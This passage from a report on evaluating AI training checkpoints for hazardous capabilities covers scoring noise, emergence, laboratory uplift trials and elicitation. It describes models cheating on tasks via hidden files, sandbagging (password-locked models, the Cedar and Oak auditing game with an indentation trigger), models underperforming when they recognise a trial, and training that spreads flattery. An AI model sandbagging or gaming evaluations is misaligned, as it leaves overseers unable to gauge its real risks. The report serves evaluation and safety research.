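METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which partly explains why the interval is so wide.

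The same thing can happen to a simple percentage score. Suppose a checkpoint attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its score is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if the script discards those attempts. With an alert threshold of 50 percent, the checkpoint triggers a warning only if cheating counts as success.

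None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure hides the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skills it hasn't shown. Getting at hidden files is itself a form of hacking, though, so a cybersecurity suite ought to record it. Over a series of checkpoints, a growing tendency to cheat can look like a gain or a loss in ability, depending on the rule. A developer could record all three scores and have a person read the transcripts whenever the scores fall on different sides of the threshold. It should also keep the instructions the same for every checkpoint, because METR believes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

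All of this depends on detecting the cheating, which a script that checks only the final answer can't do. METR also used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An unattended script that compares one score with one threshold doesn't use any such additional evidence.

### From test scores to laboratory results

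An accurate grade may still be a poor guide to harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. The other 76 worked without AI.

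Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type commonly used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

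Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five with internet access but no models (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's ran from about a quarter to 2.6 times. One of the available models was o3, which had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

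The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they estimated an average improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

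The chat records may explain why a strong test score did not carry over to participants' work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize such errors. About 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although much of the work involves judging how things look. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

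However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so finishing did not show that a participant could run a whole project. The trial did not test how much the models would help trained biologists.

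The models in the trial are also old by now. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in August 2025, near the end of the trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much a current model would help, though it is still good evidence that a high written score can overstate practical help.

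On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A suite built from such tasks could therefore show a large increase in hazard even if success in the laboratory had barely changed.

Planning studies fall somewhere in between. In a study for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), participants had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. Graders scored the plans on 14 weighted indicators that specialists had helped develop. The report concludes that neither of the models it compared gives novices material help. That is too strong, because the report also says that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier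 and did not produce a statistically significant result, so the study could have missed a real effect.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern across stages of biological weapons development. Models already help a great deal with ideas and information, and they score near the maximum on the long-form questions that test this. Their help with design work is substantial but still has room to grow. Their help across the whole process is low and uncertain, and it doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. The long-form questions are of little use as an alarm because nearly every late checkpoint would set it off. Harder design and troubleshooting tasks would work better, but a developer would still need human trials to measure help with bench work.

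According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, human trials may understate a model's capabilities if the model recognizes the trial and underperforms. This is one possible explanation for a dip in the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder still to score with a script, because the harm is a change in what people believe or do. A model grader can rate how well an argument reads. Dev and colleagues tested this on 235 persuasive essays by school students, which experts had graded from 1 to 6. The best grader's average error was 11.9 percent of the scale, and GPT-4.1's grades were significantly closer to the experts' than those of a small group of untrained people.

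The automatic grades agreed fairly well with the experts' grades, but the experts were grading the quality of the writing, not its power to persuade. A crude message aimed at a particular person's fears may change their mind more readily than a well-organized essay. A developer could have one model try to persuade another that plays a member of the public, and count how often the second model changes its stated view. This test would take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint, but the developer would need to compare its results regularly with those from real people, since a simulated listener may be much easier or harder to persuade.

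Randomized experiments measure the effect directly. Hong and colleagues list political persuasion among the fields where such trials have been informative, often with results that benchmarks would not have predicted.

### Which hazards a script can score

In the table, a proxy is something a script can score that is related to the hazard but isn't the harmful act itself.

| Hazard | Scorable now | Scorable by proxy | Needs people |
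|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hidden strings, working exploits, steps through a simulated network | Attacks on real, defended networks | Review of suspected cheating |
| Automated AI research | Program speed, model accuracy, hidden software tests | Replication of papers, with a model judge | Choice of research problems, usefulness of the code to others |
| Biological weapons: knowledge and planning | Multiple-choice answers, computer designs that code can check | Written protocols, with a model grader | Regular checks on the grader, planning studies |
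| Biological weapons: laboratory work | None | Troubleshooting questions | Randomized laboratory trials |
| Persuasion | None | Quality of argument, effect on simulated listeners | Experiments that measure changes in belief or behaviour |

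## Studies of how scores change from checkpoint to checkpoint

A score can rise or fall between two checkpoints even if the model's ability hasn't changed, so a developer needs to know how much a test's results vary by chance before acting on a rise. Most public evidence on this variation comes from small open models, because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints of their largest models.

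### Score curves from open models

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a set of language models for research on training. All of them were trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text used in training up to that point. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each model has 154 checkpoints, most of them 2.1 billion tokens apart in a run of 300 billion.

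A typical score curve starts near the level of guessing, climbs and then flattens. In the circuit study, simple skills, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", tended to appear after about the same number of training tokens in models of different sizes. If dangerous skills followed the same pattern, a developer could train a small model first to learn when to watch the large one closely. But planning an intrusion is much harder than choosing a verb form, and a small model may never learn to do it.

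Scores rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of training.

### Sampling error

Some of this variation comes from having few questions. If a checkpoint answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

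√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. If the developer tests the next checkpoint on a different 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A rise from 50 to 60 percent is then only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Using the same questions for both checkpoints reduces the error because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Let g be the share of questions that the model newly gets right, and l the share it newly gets wrong. The standard error of the change is

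√((g + l − (g − l)²)/n).

If the later checkpoint gains 15 questions and loses 5, the score again rises by 10 points, but the standard error is only 4.4 points. The rise is now 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real change. (A developer that makes hundreds of such comparisons will still see a few large differences by chance.)

Random sampling of answers also makes scores vary. A model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it calculates, so the same checkpoint may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this variation. If a suite has 100 tasks, and the model has a 90 percent chance of solving each task in one half and a 10 percent chance in the other half, its expected score is 50 percent, and sampling alone gives a single run's score a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

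| | One attempt per task | 16 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the score | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error of the change between two equally able checkpoints, same tasks | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |

Repeated attempts are therefore a good way to detect change, but they barely improve the estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. To improve that estimate, the developer needs more tasks. The estimate matters for an alert threshold because the threshold applies to the score itself, not to the change since the last checkpoint.

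### Learning rate and answer format

The training schedule can also affect scores. The learning rate sets how far each update shifts the weights, and developers commonly lower it towards the end of a run. While the rate is high, scores may fluctuate more between checkpoints because the weights move further. When it falls, scores often settle and improve, so a forecast made halfway through training can be too low even if the model was learning steadily.

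A late rise in score may also mean that the model has learned to answer in the format the test requires. This is one possible reason tuned and untuned checkpoints diverged in *No Second Run*. A developer can check for this effect by giving each checkpoint harmless questions in the same format as the hazardous ones. If both scores jump together, the model has probably learned the format or improved in general, but if only the hazardous score jumps, the change is more likely to be specific to the hazardous subject.

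Neither explanation justifies ignoring an alert. If a checkpoint begins to show a capability that earlier checkpoints already had, it is more useful to an attacker than the one before it, and the earlier scores understated that capability.

### Which benchmarks separate change from noise

Heineman and colleagues compared 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. They used several hundred models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, including the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models. They aimed to help developers choose training data and predict the scores of larger models, but their measure is also useful for a checkpoint suite.

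The measure is a signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the largest difference in score between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average. Suppose a group of models averages 40 percent on a test, with a best score of 50 and a worst of 34. Late in training, a typical model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The signal is then 16/40 = 0.4, the noise is 0.8/40 = 0.02, and the ratio is 20.

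To check that the last few checkpoints give a fair sample of the noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten differing only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of their data. Across benchmarks, noise in the final checkpoints correlated closely with the variation from starting weights (R² of 0.82), from data order (0.86) and between checkpoints over the whole run (0.95). A developer can therefore use a single run to learn which tests are noisy, which matters when a second run would be very expensive.

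Developers often train two small models on different data and assume that the better model's data will also be better for a large model. This assumption held more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio explained about 63 percent of the variation between benchmarks in how often the assumption held, while signal or noise alone had little correlation with it.

Adding questions does not always raise the ratio. Some benchmarks had a higher ratio after Heineman and colleagues removed nine tenths of the questions, and a selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Mislabelled questions may be part of the reason. Half of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Some benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no test BoolQ, have little sampling error but still fluctuate a lot between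 checkpoints, so the standard-error formulas above can't replace measurements from a real run.

The largest improvements came from changing the score. Instead of marking an answer right or wrong, the script can measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

A lower value is better. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios for models with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

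| Benchmark | Skill | Ratio with usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 6.1 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | Programming | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1.2 | 7.0 |

The improvement was greatest on tasks that small models almost always fail, where the usual score hardly moves. Bits per byte also gave better predictions of large models' results on most benchmarks, but on SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent.

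If experts supplied a reference answer to a written biology question, a developer could score a checkpoint by the probability it gives that answer, even if the checkpoint is too weak to write a usable answer itself. This works less well for hacking, where many command sequences may succeed and the reference contains only one. A model can also give a high probability to a correct protocol someone shows it without being able to produce one.

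The ratio needs adapting for an alarm, because its signal is the spread between different models and a developer wants to notice growth within a single model. The developer could instead divide the smallest rise it cares about by the usual fluctuation between checkpoints. If it wants to catch a rise of 10 points and scores normally vary by 2, the ratio is 5. Measuring fluctuation in points, rather than relative to the average score, also avoids overstating noise when scores are low. A hazard score that moves between 1 and 3 percent is extremely noisy relative to its average, but the movement may not matter.

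Averaging scores over several checkpoints also reduced noise. When Heineman and colleagues ranked partly trained models, a moving average of each model's scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's score at almost any point in training. Unlike the Ling team's weight averaging, this method keeps a separate score for every checkpoint. But it delays alarms, because when a score jumps by 20 points, an average of the last five checkpoints rises by only 4 points at first. Setting alerts on both the single score and the average would be safer.

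### The dispute over sudden gains

Smoothing and forecasting work best when ability grows gradually. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and seem to appear suddenly beyond a certain size or amount of compute. If dangerous skills appear this way, a developer gets little warning from earlier scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and mostly found smooth curves. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and only an exact match counts, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 percent, the score rises from 0.6 to 2.8, 11 and 35 percent, which looks like a sudden gain even though per-token accuracy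 improved at a constant rate. Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

Their argument is about whether a gain is predictable, and a predictable gain can still be harmful. An exploit with one wrong step usually fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of what an attacker could do. The smoother score is still useful as an early warning, as is the count of completed steps in a long attack.

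Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over four options scores 0.75, and a perfect one scores 0. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

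This is fairly strong evidence that scoring doesn't explain the whole jump, but it doesn't show what changed inside the model. Both tests are multiple choice, and a model may know a subject long before it learns to connect an answer with its letter. If so, part of the jump would come from learning the format.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that changing the metric removes the jumps, citing tasks where they remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticizes one test for emergence, which requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference between neighbouring models. This test is too strict for developers watching for dangerous skills. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the ratio is only 8.5, so the test does not count the 70-point jump as emergent.

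Chance can affect whether a score jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums. Some models did well and others badly, and the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token. A skill might therefore appear in one training run but not in another that differs only in its seed, so the previous model's score curve may not reliably predict the next one's.

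The 2025 work on phase transitions measured properties of text, such as word length and vocabulary, in small models. Several of these continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, which the paper presents as a sign of real reorganization. But they don't measure useful or dangerous skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that researchers observe capability jumps but lack a concise theory that predicts them.

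Both sides have good evidence for part of their case, since some jumps disappear when the scoring changes and others don't. A developer can prepare for both kinds without settling the dispute. Recording a smooth score next to the pass rate gives early warning of jumps that depend on the scoring, and testing often enough catches the others soon after they happen. Fine-tuning an early checkpoint may also reveal a skill that is about to appear.

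### Hazardous knowledge

These studies used general benchmarks, and hazardous knowledge may build up differently because it depends on a small number of specialized documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering those documents out of pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

Testing every checkpoint can also help show whether data filtering works. If it does, a filtered model's score on hazardous questions should stay close to the level of guessing. A steady rise would suggest that the filter missed something or that the model is working out answers from harmless science. Researchers could study this question with models like Pythia, because they could look up the data the model was trained on just before a rise.

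The materials for *Deep Ignorance* also include prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A model trained on such text could learn the facts and the exam format together, so its score might rise faster than its practical knowledge. The harmless questions in the same format would help to separate knowledge of the facts from familiarity with the format.

### Reinforcement learning

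A rising score during reinforcement learning can reflect several different changes. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) studied search agents whose exact-match scores rose by up to 32 points. It split each attempt between the trained agent and its earlier version, assigning each of four jobs to one or the other: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. It tried all 16 combinations to measure how much each job contributed to the gain. Better queries never accounted for more than 15 percent. Answer extraction accounted for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already gave well-formed answers. A developer who saw only the total score might think the agent had become much better at searching.

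Some evidence suggests that models change in an orderly way during reinforcement learning. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found across 13 models that the main part of the weight change followed a straight line. By extrapolating from early checkpoints, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times and kept over 96 percent of reasoning performance. A developer could perhaps use the same method to build a preview of a later checkpoint and run hazard tests on it. The results would be a rough forecast, because the preview might keep most of the later checkpoint's reasoning performance but lack a skill that checkpoint had newly learned.

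Other work studies changes in a model's propensities instead of its capabilities. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The team tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework is mainly meant to find the causes of misaligned traits so that developers can remove them. Redwood Research had earlier described a qualitative version, in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected.

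Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a similar idea a compact form. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of ω and s:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 20 percent of answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of those answers 1.1 times as likely and every other answer 0.975 times as likely. Flattery then rises to 22 percent of answers, even if training rewarded only correct answers and those answers tended to be flattering.

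Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters. It answered arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation closely tracked this change.

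The same equation would apply to a capability if s recorded whether an answer solved a hazardous task, but it would give poor warning. Calculating ω requires the checkpoint after the update, so the equation can only explain a change that has already happened. And if none of the sampled answers solves the task, the estimated covariance is zero, even if the model is close to acquiring the skill.

### Limits of small open models

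Small models are most useful for studying the tests themselves. Researchers can train 20 copies of a small model to measure the effect of chance, which nobody would do with a frontier model. They can also publish every checkpoint for others to examine, and check whether a metric is noisy or a question set is badly labelled before a developer relies on it.

These studies can't show when a frontier model will acquire a skill that small models never reach. Pythia's models were trained on about a fortieth of the amount of text used in *No Second Run*, and the benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* mostly have short answers. Scores on attacks that take hundreds of steps could be much noisier, and long reinforcement learning runs may produce score curves unlike those in pretraining studies.

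Some outside evaluators are now getting better access to training checkpoints. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Apollo will receive selected checkpoints, with the tools and compute to test them. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so people outside the companies may see how frontier models' propensities change during training before they see how dangerous capabilities change.

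## Experiments on what elicitation adds to a raw score

Random noise moves a checkpoint's score a few points up or down, but weak elicitation nearly always lowers it, sometimes by far more. This is why OpenAI described its GPT-4.5 scores as lower bounds. How a developer can correct for this depends on why the score is low.

| Reason for a low score | What raises it | Can a script do this on every checkpoint? |
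|---|---|---|
| The unfinished model can't follow the format or use the tools | Brief tuning, worked examples in the prompt, scoring by probability | Mostly |
| The model refuses | Testing a helpful-only version | Yes, once the developer has a way to produce one |
| Prompts and tools are weak | Better agent software, prompts that the model revises itself | Partly, since people still have to design the tools |
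| Attempts are few or short | Repeated attempts, larger token budgets | Yes, at a cost |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Partly, since someone has to supply the answers |
| The ability isn't there yet | Further training | No, though a script can help to forecast it |

The categories overlap. If a checkpoint does much better after fine-tuning, it may have already known the subject or learned some of it from the examples, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

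### Unfinished checkpoints

A model can lose marks by not finishing its answers. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared a small mathematics model with ten versions that various groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On problems the original model rarely solved, training tended to help more when the original had more often stopped without giving a final answer. The correlation was only 0.26, so missing answers explain some of the gain but probably not most of it.

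Agent tasks are harder for an unfinished model because a base model usually can't write valid commands for its tools, so it scores about zero however much it knows about programming. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (*Before They Can Solve*, 2026) avoided this problem by starting the base model partway through a solution. They collected successful software repairs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, replayed each one, and ran the task's own tests after every change to the code. The decisive step was the first change that made the tests pass. The base model received everything before that step. A script then measured how much probability the model gave to the decisive change, asked it to pick that change from four options, and let it write its own continuation up to 16 times to see whether any passed.

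Yu and colleagues tried this on ten public base models and compared the results with the same models' scores after post-training. The rank correlations were 0.964 for the probability test, 0.903 for the multiple-choice test and 0.988 for the written continuations. HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, had a correlation of −0.394, so it did not predict which base models would become better agents.

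A developer could convert a hacking task in the same way, by replaying a successful intrusion up to the command before the decisive one. This requires an intrusion that a person or model has already completed, so it can't detect an entirely new skill. The correlations also describe how ten quite different models rank, but neighbouring checkpoints of one run are much more alike. An alert threshold also needs a predicted score as well as a rank.

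### Models with a password

To judge an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose real ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password to show how much there was to recover.

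They did this for programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the correct option carries little information. The ability to criticize code never fully returned.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own hidden ability, no matter how many answers they added. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, because people may be unable to demonstrate the best work a model can do.

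Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism. It did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model solved problems so rarely that training had little to reinforce. The same problem arises on the hardest tasks in a hazard suite, which are the ones a developer most wants to check.

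Greenblatt and colleagues added their lock after pretraining, which may have made it unusually easy to remove. In one test, tiny models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Real hidden abilities may also lack a clear trigger like a password.

Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), they found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities, while adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations did not. Le and colleagues attribute this failure to a threshold in the lock, below which changes to the activations have no effect. Their own method moves one component of the activations close to the value it has when the model answers honestly. Across eleven locked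 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

This method could suit a checkpoint suite because a developer might be able to prepare it on harmless material. Le and colleagues found a component using grade-school science questions, and adjusting it also elicited answers on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. But the relevant component differed depending on whether the underperformance came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a model had learned to underperform by itself, the developer wouldn't know in advance which component to adjust.

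### An auditing game

In the password experiments, the researchers know that the model is hiding something, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, didn't tell the testers which models were sandbagging, the usual word for deliberately underperforming. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models and gave them to a blue team, which had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

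Two of the five models underperformed. The red team trained Cedar, which has 70 billion parameters, to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges, and only when its tool description used the normal four-space indentation. It performed at full ability when the indentation was two spaces. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

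The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. One model it suspected was a copy of the small reference model it already had, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

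In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a stronger model's correct answer to one task and checked whether their scores rose on the rest of the test. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of one harmless model. But the team ran out of time before trying the method on capture-the-flag challenges, and it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. It ended with two correct classifications out of five.

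After the game, Taylor and colleagues ran the missing test. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 percentage points, while the two-space trigger raised it by only 13. The training therefore removed the underperformance and also took the model well past the level it had been hiding. Training on a demonstration also raised one harmless model's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points.

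Such a rise does not by itself identify a dishonest model, since honest models improve too. This ambiguity hardly matters for a dangerous capability evaluation, because an attacker with the weights could do the same fine-tuning, and the higher score is closer to what that attacker would get. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible underperformance without first trying to find out whether it exists.

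A script could fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on one demonstration before testing it, which would take little compute. It would need a separate demonstration for each kind of hazardous task. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its performance on others, but this generalization was almost absent in Oak, which underperformed only on some tasks.

Helpful-only training, which teaches models to stop refusing requests, would not have been enough either. When the blue team tried it, refusals fell almost to zero, but the models still hid their abilities and most scores dropped. Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, had found this kind of training effective, possibly because that work's training examples were closer to the tests.

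It is unclear how far these results apply to a model that decides for itself to underperform. Such a model might write out its reasoning about underperforming, which a monitor could notice. The red team's models had no need to do this. The model might also resist elicitation, either by doing well only on examples it recognized as training or by avoiding correct answers so consistently that reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. Both underperforming models in the main game also came from the same original model, and ten models in all, including a practice round, are too few to estimate how often these methods would work.

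### Tools, attempts and token budgets

Most elicitation in current cyber tests consists of giving the model better tools, more attempts or more room to work, and involves no hidden ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, notes that a claim about a model's capability describes only a testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited that capability.

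Some of this work is easy to automate. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compared having an agent retry capture-the-flag challenges with the same prompt to having it write itself an improved prompt before each new attempt. The agent solved more challenges in the same number of attempts when it improved its prompts, and each improved prompt needed only one extra call to the model. A script can do this unattended, though it can't invent a tool that the agent software lacks.

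Repeated attempts are a fair measure of hazard when an attacker can tell which one succeeded. This is usually true of hacking but much less true of biology, where a person with 16 conflicting protocols may have no quick way to find the right one. A biology score based on the best of 16 answers could therefore overstate the practical help.

Giving a model more tokens per attempt can also raise its score. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular argue that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8 percent of the cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On two sets of software tasks, success rates rose by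 about 25 percent as the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

A tight token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI uses for testing, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The agent suite in the cost estimates above allowed 500,000 tokens per attempt, a sixtieth of that. Every checkpoint would therefore have failed, including any that could have taken over the whole network with a larger budget.

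Giving 30 million tokens to each of the 1,600 attempts in that suite, on all 1,000 checkpoints, would take slightly more computation than the training run. The developer could instead add a single long task. Ten attempts at it on every checkpoint would take about 0.7 percent of the training run's computation, or 2.7 percent if inference is a quarter as efficient as training.

The same increase in budget can help one model much more than another. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured this on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, by working out which completed attempts would still have succeeded with a limit of 80 cents each. Removing the limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points, DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 10.3 and GPT-5.5's by 2.6. GPT-5.5 gained least because it had already finished most of the challenges it could solve. On a test of defensive security work, extra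 spending brought no meaningful improvement.

The gap can also differ between two tests of one model. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On AISI's simulated networks, it was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. More tokens could therefore add almost nothing to its score on the narrow tasks but might add a good deal on the networks.

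A fixed token limit could also distort scores across checkpoints. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason for longer, its attempts will hit the limit more often. The score might then level off or even fall while the model's ability under a generous limit continues to grow. A script can easily detect this by recording how many failed attempts ran out of tokens.

### Forecasting what later training will add

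Better testing can't reveal an ability that a model doesn't have, but fine-tuning an early checkpoint may indicate when the ability will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried this with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of openly released models. They described a model's score on a task as a function of its pretraining loss L:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

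The score stays at a floor B, roughly the level of guessing, until the loss falls to a point E. It then rises at a rate A. Fine-tuning on the task moves E so that weaker models pass it, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples D and fitted the curve

E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants. They then used the curve to work out E for the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the point where the skill should appear without any fine-tuning. Larger models in the same family showed whether the forecast was right.

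The forecasts were close on all four benchmarks, but the amount of warning varied. On MMLU, the method worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the skill. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics and only 1.9 for a test of common sense. If a skill first appeared at the end of a steady pretraining run, a factor of 4.3 would allow a forecast after about 23 percent of the run, and a factor of 1.9 after about 53 percent. For a new hazard, nobody would know beforehand which factor applied.

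Recent work forecasts much further ahead. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, help weak models with hints instead of fine-tuning them. They may show the model the start of a correct solution, show a solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Models that score near zero without help then begin to score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fit a single curve to all of the results:

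accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

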